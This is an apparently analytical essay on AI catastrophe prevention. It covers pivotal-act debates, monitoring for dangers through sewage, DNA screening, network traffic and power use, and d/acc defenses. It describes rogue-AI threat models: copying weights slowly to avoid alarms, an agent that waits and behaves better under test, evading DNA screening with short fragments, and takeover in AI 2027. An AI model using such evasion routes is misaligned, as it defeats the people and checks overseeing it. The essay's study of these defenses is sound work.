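Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs." An AI would design tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the open air and destroy every GPU on Earth. He does not advocate this, because designing machines to work in such a complicated environment would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act takes, and calls it a mild overestimate. He chose it because he thinks every real candidate is politically unacceptable, and if this one outrages readers, he can tell them he doesn't intend to do it. In a 2021 conversation he said he had a different act in mind, for which the AI would be easier to align, but he didn't describe it.

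Showing that burning GPUs is a bad plan therefore doesn't refute him, and outsiders have no concrete proposal to evaluate, only an argument that some such act is necessary.

### Why it would fall to one developer

The argument has five steps:

1. Other developers will soon match the first. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from September 2021, Yudkowsky put the gap at three months to two years. *AGI Ruin* has five more actors able to destroy the world two years after the leader.
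2. At least one of them will fail to align its system, and that failure will kill everyone.
3. Persuasion and agreements only buy time, unless progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole Earth.
4. An AI weak enough to be harmless can't stop the others. If a weak AI or unaided people could do it, somebody could do it now.
5. Whoever first controls a powerful AGI must therefore use it to stop the rest while few others have one.

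In the chat, Yudkowsky illustrated the second step with a scenario in which the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all steal the code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies. The first step looks stronger now than it did then, given how little open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Yudkowsky does not expect a pivotal act to succeed. He thinks nobody knows how to align, in the time available, an AI powerful enough to carry one out. He would accept an AGI that could do it with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Anyone who thinks ordinary politics has a reasonable chance of working would find those odds appalling.

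### What the intention does before the act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that planning such an act does damage years before anyone could carry it out. The methods he considered include hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to break their hardware, flooding the media with campaigns to get them shut down legally, and threatening them with a demonstration of power.

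A company with this plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it. As it grows, colleagues who barely know each other will start to suspect that anyone with conventional opinions might betray the plan. If the team gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut the team down or defend themselves.

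Rivals will hear about the plan too, because employees change jobs. The rivals will then fear for their property and even their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt people. Critch expects frightened rivals to race harder and take more risks, which makes it more likely that one of them builds an unsafe AGI.

Some defenders answered that developers already have overwhelming reasons to race, so the intention to carry out a pivotal act adds little. That may be true of commercial rivalry, but the intention would also affect how foreign governments respond. Under the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a company known to be planning a pivotal act would be an obvious first target for sabotage. A stronger reply is that Critch lists the harms of aiming for a unilateral act without comparing whether that or aiming for a joint act gives humanity better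 odds.

### From "someone must" to "we must"

Critch agrees that an unaligned AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build such a system eventually. The usual argument says that the leading group allows those projects to run, while Critch would say that "the world" does. He rejects the inference that the leading group should therefore attack the others. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities long before it has an AGI. It can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those people can help to regulate AI, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

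He even supports developing the weapons. He thinks humanity should have ways to disable hardware quickly, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AGI leaks onto the internet or a reckless country is building one. But he objects to AGI developers planning and building these weapons. An AGI that carries out the attack, or merely recommends it, might be deceiving its owners, and an emergency service run by someone else would not have to trust it.

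Yudkowsky replied that this was obviously impossible in real life, and told Critch to first get a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Another commenter expanded on the comparison, arguing that governments still had not banned this research even though everyone knows what a plague looks like and there is no giant profit in making one. About a year later, the commenter conceded some ground because the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI research.

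The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of demonstration Critch wanted, although nobody planned it. The promises, bills and US-Chinese incident channel that followed can't yet stop a reckless developer. Visible danger seems to make governments act, but so far they have acted more slowly than trailing developers catch up with leading ones.

### Why one act would not be enough

Burning every GPU once would not be a pivotal act, because the factories, designs and engineers would remain. Every government would now treat the attacker as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip industries and resume an AI race more hostile than before.

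The attacker would therefore have to prevent rebuilding. It could leave machines in the environment that keep destroying GPUs, but manufacturers would look for chips that the machines didn't recognize. It could use AI-driven propaganda to keep the public and its leaders opposed to AI, or it could inspect factories everywhere. All of these are permanent enforcement systems, and like Scher and colleagues' cluster limit, they would have to cover smaller and smaller computers as algorithms improved.

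Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, makes a related objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI company gains overwhelming power and uses it only for one limited policy, such as restricting computers. Christiano argues that the same power would let the company dictate any new world order it liked, and that existing states would be correct to see it as a threat to their existence. He also thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard a covert takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond.

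A pivotal act would be the most extreme form of centralized control, because one group would watch, decide and use force without anyone else's agreement. Outsiders could not easily distinguish it from an ordinary attempt to seize power with AI.

### Shortening the dangerous period

Christiano thinks AI systems could disempower humanity abruptly, and that "don't build powerful AI" is the kind of policy that has often failed. But he considers the search for a single decisive act misguided, because many ordinary uses of aligned AI would each reduce the risk. Aligned systems could speed up alignment research and demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned ones are. They could also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth.

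Free energy here means openings that nobody has taken yet, such as unpatched software that an escaped AI might break into or easy ways it might earn money to rent chips. If well-behaved AIs have already fixed the software and compete for the same profits, the escaped AI grows more slowly and people have more time to notice it.

This depends on aligned systems being nearly as capable as the dangerous one, and Christiano gives reasons to expect that. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training selects against a system that hides its abilities. So before anyone has an AI that can build Yudkowsky's tiny machines, they will have had one that did something slightly less impressive. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also greatly speed up alignment work.

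Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, makes a similar proposal about institutions. If humanity has to change direction, many people and organizations can bring about the change through separate acts. This takes more coordination than action by a single actor, but it may be more practical and carry less extreme risks.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, worked out in December 2022 what such a process might contain. He compares AI development to a race through a minefield, in which one player's mistake can kill everyone. Players who are too slow fall behind reckless ones. His hope is that cautious developers and governments will together have enough power to contain the incautious. He lists six things they can do:

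- **Alignment:** work on making AI safe, for example by using some systems to check others and by building tools that read a model's internal state.
- **Threat assessment:** measure how dangerous systems are and show other developers the results.
- **Avoiding races:** make deals, or even merge, so that companies that would both prefer to go slowly can do so.
- **Selective information sharing:** publish safety methods and warnings, but keep model weights secret and think carefully before advertising new abilities.
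- **Global monitoring:** build up from voluntary tests to regulation and treaties, so that states notice and stop dangerous projects.
- **Defensive deployment:** release powerful AI only when it is safe, then do so urgently, so that it can find security holes and compete with dangerous systems.

The last two would do much of what a pivotal act is supposed to do, without giving one company the job. Karnofsky would accept drastic action by governments based on limited information in a dire emergency, so his alternative does not exclude force.

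Karnofsky also admits that the plan could easily fail. Even if safe AI took only about 10 percent more effort than dangerous AI, some of the many developers might not make that effort. The deals to avoid races also require companies that want to slow down. In July 2025, after joining Anthropic, Karnofsky told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he strongly rejected the common view that developers all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, fewer companies would be willing to make such deals than his own list requires.

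### Replies from the defenders

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees with the critics that a plan to break the law on a world scale looks hostile and invites preemptive attacks. But she objects that they tend to assume a world with many comparable powers and a slow takeoff, in which AI goes gradually from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If one project leaps ahead of the others, the critics' preferred measures may not be available, and she asks what the most cooperative course would be then.

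Her answer is a set of public commitments. The project would promise never to make anyone predictably regret supporting it or failing to oppose it. It would obey international law unless breaking it was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe comparable to nuclear war. For example, it could sabotage a laboratory about to release a deadly AI, but only if persuasion had failed and the authorities could not act in time. When a commenter pointed out that the first promise would still allow the project to punish people who hadn't helped, she agreed that it should rule out threats.

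These commitments would answer some of Critch's worries about fear, if rivals believed them. They would also require a more capable AI than Yudkowsky's version does, because the system would have to judge what is absolutely necessary and find plans that keep all the promises, whereas a machine for destroying GPUs has one specific task.

Nate Soares of MIRI responds to the objection that a few people should not control everyone's future. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since none exists, he thinks whichever group is able to end the immediate danger should do so, then leave the larger questions to a process that allows for moral progress. He compares locking in today's values to the ancient Romans locking in theirs.

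This shows that a decent group could want to give up its power, but not that it would do so, and after a successful pivotal act nobody else could force it to. Soares relies partly on the character of alignment researchers, who he says generally take egalitarianism for granted. The people who control a leading AI company or a government project may have quite different values.

Seth Herd discusses enforcement in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, which also warns that obedient AGIs could spread until one owner attacks first and wins. He argues that with a fairly slow takeoff, the first AGI could not build machines to melt GPUs. It would have to sabotage other projects by hacking and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. This could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the owners might lack the nerve to try.

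A commenter pointed out a tension between the warning and these doubts. If the first attacker wins, a pivotal act must have been feasible, because the winning attack is one. Herd answered that an act can be possible and still very bloody, and that ethical people will hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst actor may move first. After more discussion he concluded that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before others catch up, even at some risk. He hopes that several governments will carry it out jointly, by declaring a moratorium, sharing the benefits of AI widely and using as little force as possible.

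### How takeoff speed bears on the choice

A pivotal act needs a leader that is far ahead, and how much advantage a lead of a few months gives depends on how fast AI is improving. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a developer three months ahead can get about 1.6 times as much from the same computing power as its rival. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the same three-month lead would give a nearly 90-fold advantage. A rival can defend itself and hit back against a 1.6-fold advantage, but might not be able to against a 90-fold one.

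A fast takeoff also leaves less time for persuading Critch's outsiders or for coordination among Karnofsky's cautious developers. But it makes a pivotal act more dangerous for the developer that attempts it. Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments on weaker systems, and after a sudden leap, few of those systems would be similar enough to the new one to learn from. The developer would therefore have the least reason to trust its AI when a pivotal act is most feasible.

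Christiano calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent now, so this test may distinguish slow takeoff from fast too late to help anyone choose.

More useful signs would be whether the leader's advantage is growing, whether new abilities appear in weaker form first, and whether AI that does AI research speeds up its owner more than its rivals. The evidence so far favors the critics. AI already does much of the work of developing new AI, and the leading companies have stayed within months of each other. But people still direct that work, so the lead could widen quickly once they no longer do.

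## Monitoring for dangers instead of monitoring people

Anyone who wants to stop a dangerous project first has to detect it. One way is to collect data on everyone and search it for the few people planning harm, as Bostrom's Panopticon would. The other is to put sensors where the danger would show up, such as in sewage to detect a new virus or on a data center's electricity supply, and to look at individuals only after a sensor detects something.

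Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, explained the difference between monitoring for dangers and monitoring people in a 2018 talk, using the example of a bag that may contain a bomb. Without a bomb-sniffing dog, a police officer has to open the bag to find out, and also sees everything else in it. With a dog, the officer opens only the bags that make it bark. The owner can hear whether the dog barked, so the officer can't easily lie about the reason for a search. But the dog has to be accurate, because every false bark exposes an innocent person's belongings.

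### False alarms among eight billion people

Suppose a system watches 8 billion people, one in a million of them is dangerous, and the system wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag about 8 million innocent people and at most 8,000 real threats. If d is the dangerous share of the population and f is the rate of false alarms, the share of flagged people who are dangerous is at most

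d / (d + f(1 − d))

which here is about 0.1 percent. Roughly 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false. The same test on 10,000 data centers, which is close to common counts of how many exist, would wrongly flag about ten. Inspectors could visit all ten within weeks.

The one-in-a-million figure is close to Bostrom's guess. The calculation assumes that the system catches every real threat and runs only once. If it missed a tenth of the threats, 800 dangerous people would go unnoticed. If it ran every week and its errors were independent, it would flag about 400 million innocent people and about 500 of the data centers at least once in a year.

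At ten hours per case, investigating that many people once would take 40,000 officers working full time for a year, which the world's police could manage. Weekly rounds would take about 2 million full-time officers, nearly all of them investigating innocent people. A second test with the same error rate would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's, because only 8,000 innocent people would fail both. But a novelist who researches poisons would probably fail both tests.

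Assuming the same error rate for monitoring people and buildings favors the Panopticon, since measuring a building's electricity use is easier than judging a person's intentions. But sensors at data centers produce few false alarms mainly because there are few data centers, and they can't detect anything running elsewhere.

### Sewage and air

People infected with a virus shed pieces of it, many of which end up in the sewer. Laboratories usually look for these pieces with PCR, which finds only a sequence chosen in advance. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares PCR to pressing Ctrl-F. Untargeted sequencing instead reads whatever genetic fragments are in the sample, and software flags the unusual ones by comparing them with known genomes. This method could therefore find an engineered virus that nobody had thought to look for.

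*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes CASPER, the network behind the largest public collection of such data. Between December 2023 and December 2025, CASPER collected 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states, covering 13 million people. Each sample yielded nearly 300 billion letters of genetic code. At the price of about $3 per billion letters given in the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025), sequencing each sample would cost roughly $900, excluding staff and laboratory costs.

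The UK Health Security Agency's PRISM program tests the sewage of about 25 million people in England. According to UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026), the program looks for known viruses such as norovirus and influenza and is also trying out untargeted methods. Its next phase has £3 million in funding.

Sewage monitoring doesn't require anyone's name, because each sample mixes the waste of many people, but it can still be surprisingly precise. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that took over the Nucleic Acid Observatory's work, reports that the CASPER network detected a single measles case in an area of more than a million people. At a site downstream from an international airport, the network detected a mumps vaccine strain that the United States does not use. SecureBio inferred that someone had been vaccinated shortly before flying in, but nobody identified the traveler. SecureBio says it doesn't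 know how many measles cases the network missed.

Air sampling works similarly. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that monitors found the COVID-19 virus in 98.3 percent of samples and influenza A in 17.2 percent. The influenza results rose and fell with national clinical data, but the COVID-19 results did not. A sensor that is nearly always positive gives little information about whether an outbreak is growing, though for a new virus, even one positive sample would be informative.

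These systems raise false alarms too. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) found genetic fragments in which part of a common virus was joined to a synthetic sequence, as it might be in an engineered pathogen. The fragments were probably waste from a vaccine laboratory. SecureBio now uses AI models for the first review of flagged fragments, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80 percent.

The main weakness is that warnings are slow. CASPER's fastest so far came seven days after it took the sample. If infections doubled every three days, the outbreak would be about five times as large by then. SecureBio thinks warnings could eventually come in three days, in which time the outbreak would only double. Either way, the warning comes after people are infected, so it helps only where hospitals and vaccine makers can respond.

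### Orders for synthetic DNA

Monitoring can also detect a danger before anyone is infected. A rogue AI that wanted to make a pathogen would probably need synthetic DNA, which most laboratories order from companies that can check what they ship. On November 5, 2026, the United States made such checks compulsory for purchases by federally funded researchers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. These researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which have to verify who the customer is and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

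The biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but pointed out that it covers only sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify existing DNA without ordering much of it. Privately funded customers are also exempt. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap with existing text. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that conditions on selling to the American market could spread screening to other countries without a treaty.

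Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set two targets for 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the world just meets both targets, and the 90 percent applies to the companies that screen, an attacker who picks a supplier at random would still get the DNA 28 percent of the time. Trying five suppliers would give the attacker an 81 percent chance of success, but also a 99.8 percent chance of at least one refusal. The refusals would therefore be the most valuable signal, provided suppliers report them and somebody follows up quickly.

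Screening needs more personal data than sewage does, namely the customer's identity and what they ordered. But it affects only people who buy DNA.

### Networks, AI agents and power lines

Intrusion detection software checks a computer network for patterns that match known attacks, or for behavior that is unusual for that network. The US government has a large system of this kind, EINSTEIN, which monitors traffic in and out of civilian agencies. In 2020 it missed hackers who had entered several agencies through a tampered update from the software company SolarWinds, because it relied heavily on signatures of known attacks. The security company FireEye discovered the break-in after noticing that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account.

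That example favors many separate monitors over one central one, which limits how much personal data each monitor collects. The logs used to catch an intruder also show which sites each employee visited and when. A company that keeps those logs on its own machines learns about its staff, but a government that collected them from every internet provider would learn about everyone who uses the internet.

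A thief can avoid alarms triggered by large data transfers by copying an AI model slowly. A compressed copy of Kimi K3, at about 1.4 terabytes, would take three hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Spread over 100 days, it comes to 14 gigabytes a day, about as much as a few hours of high-definition video. Fake passwords planted as bait are a better way to detect a thief. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so there are few false alarms, and the check needs no data about ordinary users.

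Identifiers for AI agents would add a different kind of signal. These are signed digital labels that show a website which company runs the agent. OpenAI began signing the web requests of its ChatGPT agent in 2025 so that sites could verify where they came from. A rogue AI would discard its label or steal another one, so the scheme would help mainly if nearly all legitimate agents carried labels and an unlabeled agent stood out. However, a rogue agent could pretend to be a person, and websites might respond by asking every visitor to prove their identity, so that a system for monitoring AI would become one for monitoring people.

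Electricity and heat are harder to fake. Nearly all the power a chip uses turns into heat that the building has to get rid of, so a large data center shows up on a utility's meters and in infrared satellite images. Neither method requires knowing who uses the machines. Smaller clusters are harder to identify this way. A cluster of 1,160 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^25 operations in 100 days, draws about 1.5 megawatts, roughly as much as a large hospital, so an inspector would need chip records or a visit to tell the two apart.

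### Checking a fact without seeing the rest

Promises to use data for only one purpose are hard to enforce because once people share information, they can no longer control what the recipient does with it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the "copy problem." The remedy is to share only the answer to one question and keep the underlying data where it is.

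Garfinkel gives the example of a person who robs three banks, where police may want to know whose phone was near all three. In the past, police have collected tens of thousands of people's records from nearby cell towers and searched for a match. Researchers showed in 2014 that phone companies and police can compute the overlap jointly, so that police receive only the one or two names that appear in all three sets of records. Garfinkel also describes a way to find tax fraud by detecting when one company's reported purchase doesn't match another's reported sale, without collecting either company's books. He believes Estonia has used this method.

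With a simple form of secure joint computation, companies can calculate a total without revealing their individual numbers. Suppose three cloud companies want to know how many chips a customer rents from them in total. The numbers are 300, 500 and 400, but no company wants to reveal its own. Each company splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, some of them negative, then keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Each company adds the three parts it holds and publishes the result. The three results add up to 1,200, although no company has seen another's number. A regulator with a limit of 1,000 chips would learn that the customer had passed it. This works only if the customer uses the same identity at all three companies, which a rogue AI with several stolen accounts would not do.

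A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, you could prove to a color-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colors. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, and asks you whether they changed places. If you couldn't see a difference, you would have to guess, and you would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the colors differ but hasn't learned which ball is which color.

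A data center could use a mathematical version to prove that no job in its encrypted logs went over a legal limit, without revealing its customers' code. The proof covers only what is in the logs, so inspectors would still need Shavit's chip records or something similar to catch a job that the owner left out. These proofs also take far more computing than the calculation they check, so they are practical for verifying a summary of a training run but not the full run.

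The same tools can hold the people doing the monitoring to account. Garfinkel cites 2016 work by Joshua Kroll showing that an agency can often prove it is following an approved procedure without publishing the details. That would suit DNA suppliers, since Monrad and colleagues want attackers to remain unsure which companies would let an order through. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), Bluemke, Collins and colleagues expect that much of the software could serve several purposes in AI governance, including outside audits.

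SecureDNA, a free screening service that Esvelt helped found, already checks DNA orders as short as 30 base pairs and uses encryption to hide the customer's sequence from its own servers.

Nielsen proposes a more ambitious goal, "provably beneficial surveillance," as a counterpart to proposals for provably safe AI. The surveillance would have to detect and suppress catastrophic risks while protecting liberties at least as well as they are protected today. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and real-world safeguards elsewhere. He is hopeful because past surveillance systems had little outside oversight or competition and rarely divided the work among people with different motives, so many obvious improvements remain untried.

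Nielsen does not offer a design. He is puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft, which he thinks know far more about people than the East German secret police did, have done less harm than he would have expected. This is weak evidence that a government system would be safe, because those companies can't arrest anyone. Nielsen later came to think that such surveillance would have to decentralize power to work, which fits poorly with his earlier observation that surveillance tends naturally toward monopoly.

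### Rogue systems that leave no outside sign

Sensors can detect a rogue AI only when it does something that they measure.

| What the rogue AI does | Where a sign could appear | When there is no sign |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a more capable successor | Power use, heat, chip records | It uses a small cluster, or hides the work inside a legal training run |
| Copies its weights out of a laboratory | Network traffic | It sends them slowly, or a person carries them out |
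| Runs on a rented server | Billing records, a missing identifier | It pays on time with a stolen identity |
| Orders material for a pathogen | DNA screening | The supplier doesn't screen, or the pieces are too short |
| Releases a pathogen | Sewage and air | For the first days after release |
| Does its assigned work and waits | Only inside the developer's own systems | Always, from outside |

The hardest AI system to detect is one that waits. An AI agent that works inside a company and has picked up a goal nobody intended may do exactly what its developers expect until it sees an opportunity. Monitoring chips and electricity wouldn't reveal it, because it runs on chips the company has registered and uses electricity the utility expects. Only people with access to its logs, test results or internal workings could notice a problem, and they might miss it, particularly if the agent behaves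 better when it suspects a test.

A late warning is still useful if there is time to act on it. An agent that has to earn money, rent servers and order materials may set off several sensors before it can do serious harm, but one that already has access to a power grid may need only a single step. Sensors therefore help meet only the looser standards of success, by making the slow routes to serious harm riskier for the AI.

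### When monitoring outgrows its purpose

Sewage monitoring has expanded beyond its first purpose. *Comparative Analysis of Viral Communities in Hospital, University and Urban Wastewater* traces it from tests for poliovirus in the 1960s to tests for illicit drugs in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and later for antimicrobial resistance. PRISM grew out of a British polio program, and UKHSA now plans to explore sampling at hospitals and transport hubs. Its stated aim is to "sample once – test many." Most of these additions are good for public health. Drug testing is more sensitive, because the police have an interest in the results and a mixed sample protects privacy less when fewer people contribute to it. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the COVID-19 virus in the sewage of one dormitory, tested everyone there and identified two infected students.

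Singapore's contact tracing shows a more serious kind of drift. In 2020 the government introduced TraceTogether, an app that recorded which phones had been near each other, and a minister said the government would use the data only to trace infections. In January 2021 the government told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and that they had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then passed a law restricting police use to seven categories of serious crime. The drift was possible because the health ministry held the key that linked each phone's codes to a person.

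Germany's Corona-Warn-App, which people downloaded more than 40 million times, had the same purpose but no such key. Phones exchanged random codes and stored them. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, that phone published its own codes, and every other phone compared them with the codes it had stored. The app later gained functions such as storing vaccination certificates, but it never became a tool for criminal investigators, because no office had a list of who had met whom. Germany switched off its warnings in 2023.

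A single operator therefore doesn't make drift inevitable unless that operator can read everything and easily reuse it. Monitoring systems can be designed to limit drift, though this sometimes makes them worse at detecting threats. For example, a PCR test for measles can reveal only measles. Untargeted sequencing can find a threat that nobody predicted, but for the same reason, people can use its data to answer questions that nobody had approved when the laboratory took the sample.

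With data centers, better algorithms could push regulators to monitor ever smaller clusters, causing the drift even if the operator behaved well. Sixteen chips, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, could fit in a garage. Federal agents were already using heat sensors at that scale in 1992, when they pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon to look for a cannabis grower's lamps. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that they had needed a warrant, and observed that such a device might reveal when someone inside takes a bath.

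## Building defenses that many people hold

Monitoring can warn people of a danger, but much of the protection has to be in place before the warning comes, in buildings, computers and clinics with millions of different owners.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to build that protection deliberately. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he named his program d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential, which here means speeding up some technologies more than others. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) defined the program more briefly as building technologies that shift the balance between attack and defense toward defense, without handing more power to central authorities.

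Buterin thinks defense and decentralization depend on each other. Where defense is easy, small and free societies can survive. He cites Switzerland, which owes part of its independence to its mountains. Where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest rules, or they accept a protector who then stays in charge permanently. Spreading powerful tools without building defenses therefore leads back to central control. But if a single authority builds the defenses, it can itself be the source of the danger or make a mistake that affects everyone. As an example of such a mistake, he notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 is airborne.

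d/acc is an attempt to raise C*, the capability at which a rogue AI would overwhelm society's defenses.

### What the defenses do

Buterin has put the most money into defenses against disease, through a fund called Balvi. Filters and ventilation remove viruses from indoor air, and lamps that emit far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, inactivate them. With fast tests, people can find out they are infected and stay at home. Clinics could make vaccines locally from open-source instructions. Buterin wants these vaccines to be available within a month of detecting an outbreak, far sooner than the first COVID-19 vaccines were.

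Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, guesses that better air would cut transmission fourfold, immediate testing threefold and stronger immune defenses in the airways 1.5-fold. If so, the three measures together would cut transmission 18-fold. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so with all three measures each case would lead to at most one more, and the outbreak would die out.

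These defenses need no central operator. A school can install a filter without asking anyone, and the filter works against viruses that nobody has identified yet. But many schools have to install one. Suppose each of the three measures reached only half of all transmission. The share that remained would be

(1 − 0.5 × 3/4) × (1 − 0.5 × 2/3) × (1 − 0.5 × 1/3) ≈ 0.35

which is a cut of about 2.9-fold instead of 18-fold. That might just stop the original strain of COVID-19, but each measles case would still infect four to six people.

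For computers, Buterin favors tools that limit what a successful attack can reach. Many phones keep their most sensitive keys on a separate chip that stays protected even if someone hacks the rest of the phone. Browsers run programs in a sandbox, which keeps the programs from reading the user's other files. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that code does what its specification says. Anyone can check the proof, so users don't have to trust the company that wrote the code.

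Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run. AI that finds bugs favors attackers only until developers have it too, because developers can then run it on every new version and fix the flaws before release. He expects some flaws to survive where nobody stated precisely what the program should do, or where companies prefer new features to security, but he thinks life-critical systems can avoid both problems. He admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among security experts. Part of his evidence is a trend in bug rates from an AI-generated survey.

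Buterin uses "info-defense" to mean defense in cases where reasonable people disagree about who the attacker is, such as a misleading post about an election. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, shows readers a correction only if users from across the political spectrum approve it, so no editor decides what is true. Buterin also wants people to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker already scans messages on the user's phone. Each person would then have a slightly weaker AI to help them against an extremely persuasive one. If universal adoption is too slow, he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the key decisions.

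The last group of defenses concerns physical supply. Buterin expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than the blasts and initial radiation, so he wants communities to be able to live for a while without distant suppliers. A town with solar panels, batteries and its own water could also get through an AI attack on the national grid. Some of his examples are less decentralized than they look. Starlink, the satellite internet service that has helped keep Ukraine connected, needs little equipment on the ground, but one company, SpaceX, runs it.

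### Two fallbacks

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said d/acc would be a good plan if there were 50 years to carry it out, but superintelligence might be only a few years away. He responded with two measures to slow the danger.

He would start with legal liability. Making users pay for the harm their AI causes would encourage them to choose tools they can control instead of systems that act on their own. Because many users couldn't afford the damages, he would also consider holding AI service providers and developers liable. His most unusual idea is to hold the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. Every hospital, bank and cloud company would then have a financial reason to secure its machines, and no regulator would have to inspect them.

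This rule could be harsh on victims. If the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had gone on to cause a disaster from its servers, Hugging Face would have owed damages. Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them. Buterin points out that liability doesn't apply to militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

If liability is not enough, he would build the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Every industrial-scale AI chip would contain a component that stops it from running unless it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so the signers couldn't exempt anyone.

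This measure is centralized control as defined here, since a few bodies would jointly decide whether anyone could run AI on a large scale, and the chips would enforce the decision. It is narrower than most versions because the signers make only one choice. Still, all three bodies must sign, so any one of them could stop the world's large AI systems by refusing. A pause would also switch off most of the well-behaved AI that defenders were using.

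Buterin calls both measures temporary stopgaps, because something that takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, they would make up for a 90 percent cut in computing power in about 1.3 years and a 99 percent cut in about 2.6 years. It would probably take longer in practice, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms.

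### The argument over AI 2027

Buterin's July 2025 essay was a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In one of the scenario's two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains the trust of governments and expands its factories. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens, triggers the pathogens with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

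Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses stay about the same, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and even aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He doesn't promise that people would win a war against the leading AI, but he thinks a high chance that its attack would at least partly fail could deter an AI that already has a strong position to lose.

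His defenses work only if local forces that don't take orders from the AI run physical security, the AI can't hack every country's defenses at once, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He therefore prefers defenses that "armor the sheep," such as air filters, to ones that "hunt down all the wolves," such as a worldwide surveillance system. A powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack, while air filters would give it nothing comparable to take over.

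Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armor is better when it is an option, but thinks it sometimes isn't. Society deals with murder by catching murderers, for example, because giving everyone body armor wouldn't be feasible. He would decide case by case, and for superintelligence he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs are always aligned, in which case weaker ones might be misaligned without disaster.

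The comparison with murder is limited because police can catch murderers by being stronger than them, but nobody can hunt down the strongest AI if it goes rogue. Kokotajlo's position is consistent with this, since he wants to prevent that situation, but his strategy has no second line of defense if alignment fails. He also opposes a single dominant AI project and favors international coordination, which he compares to the UN Security Council.

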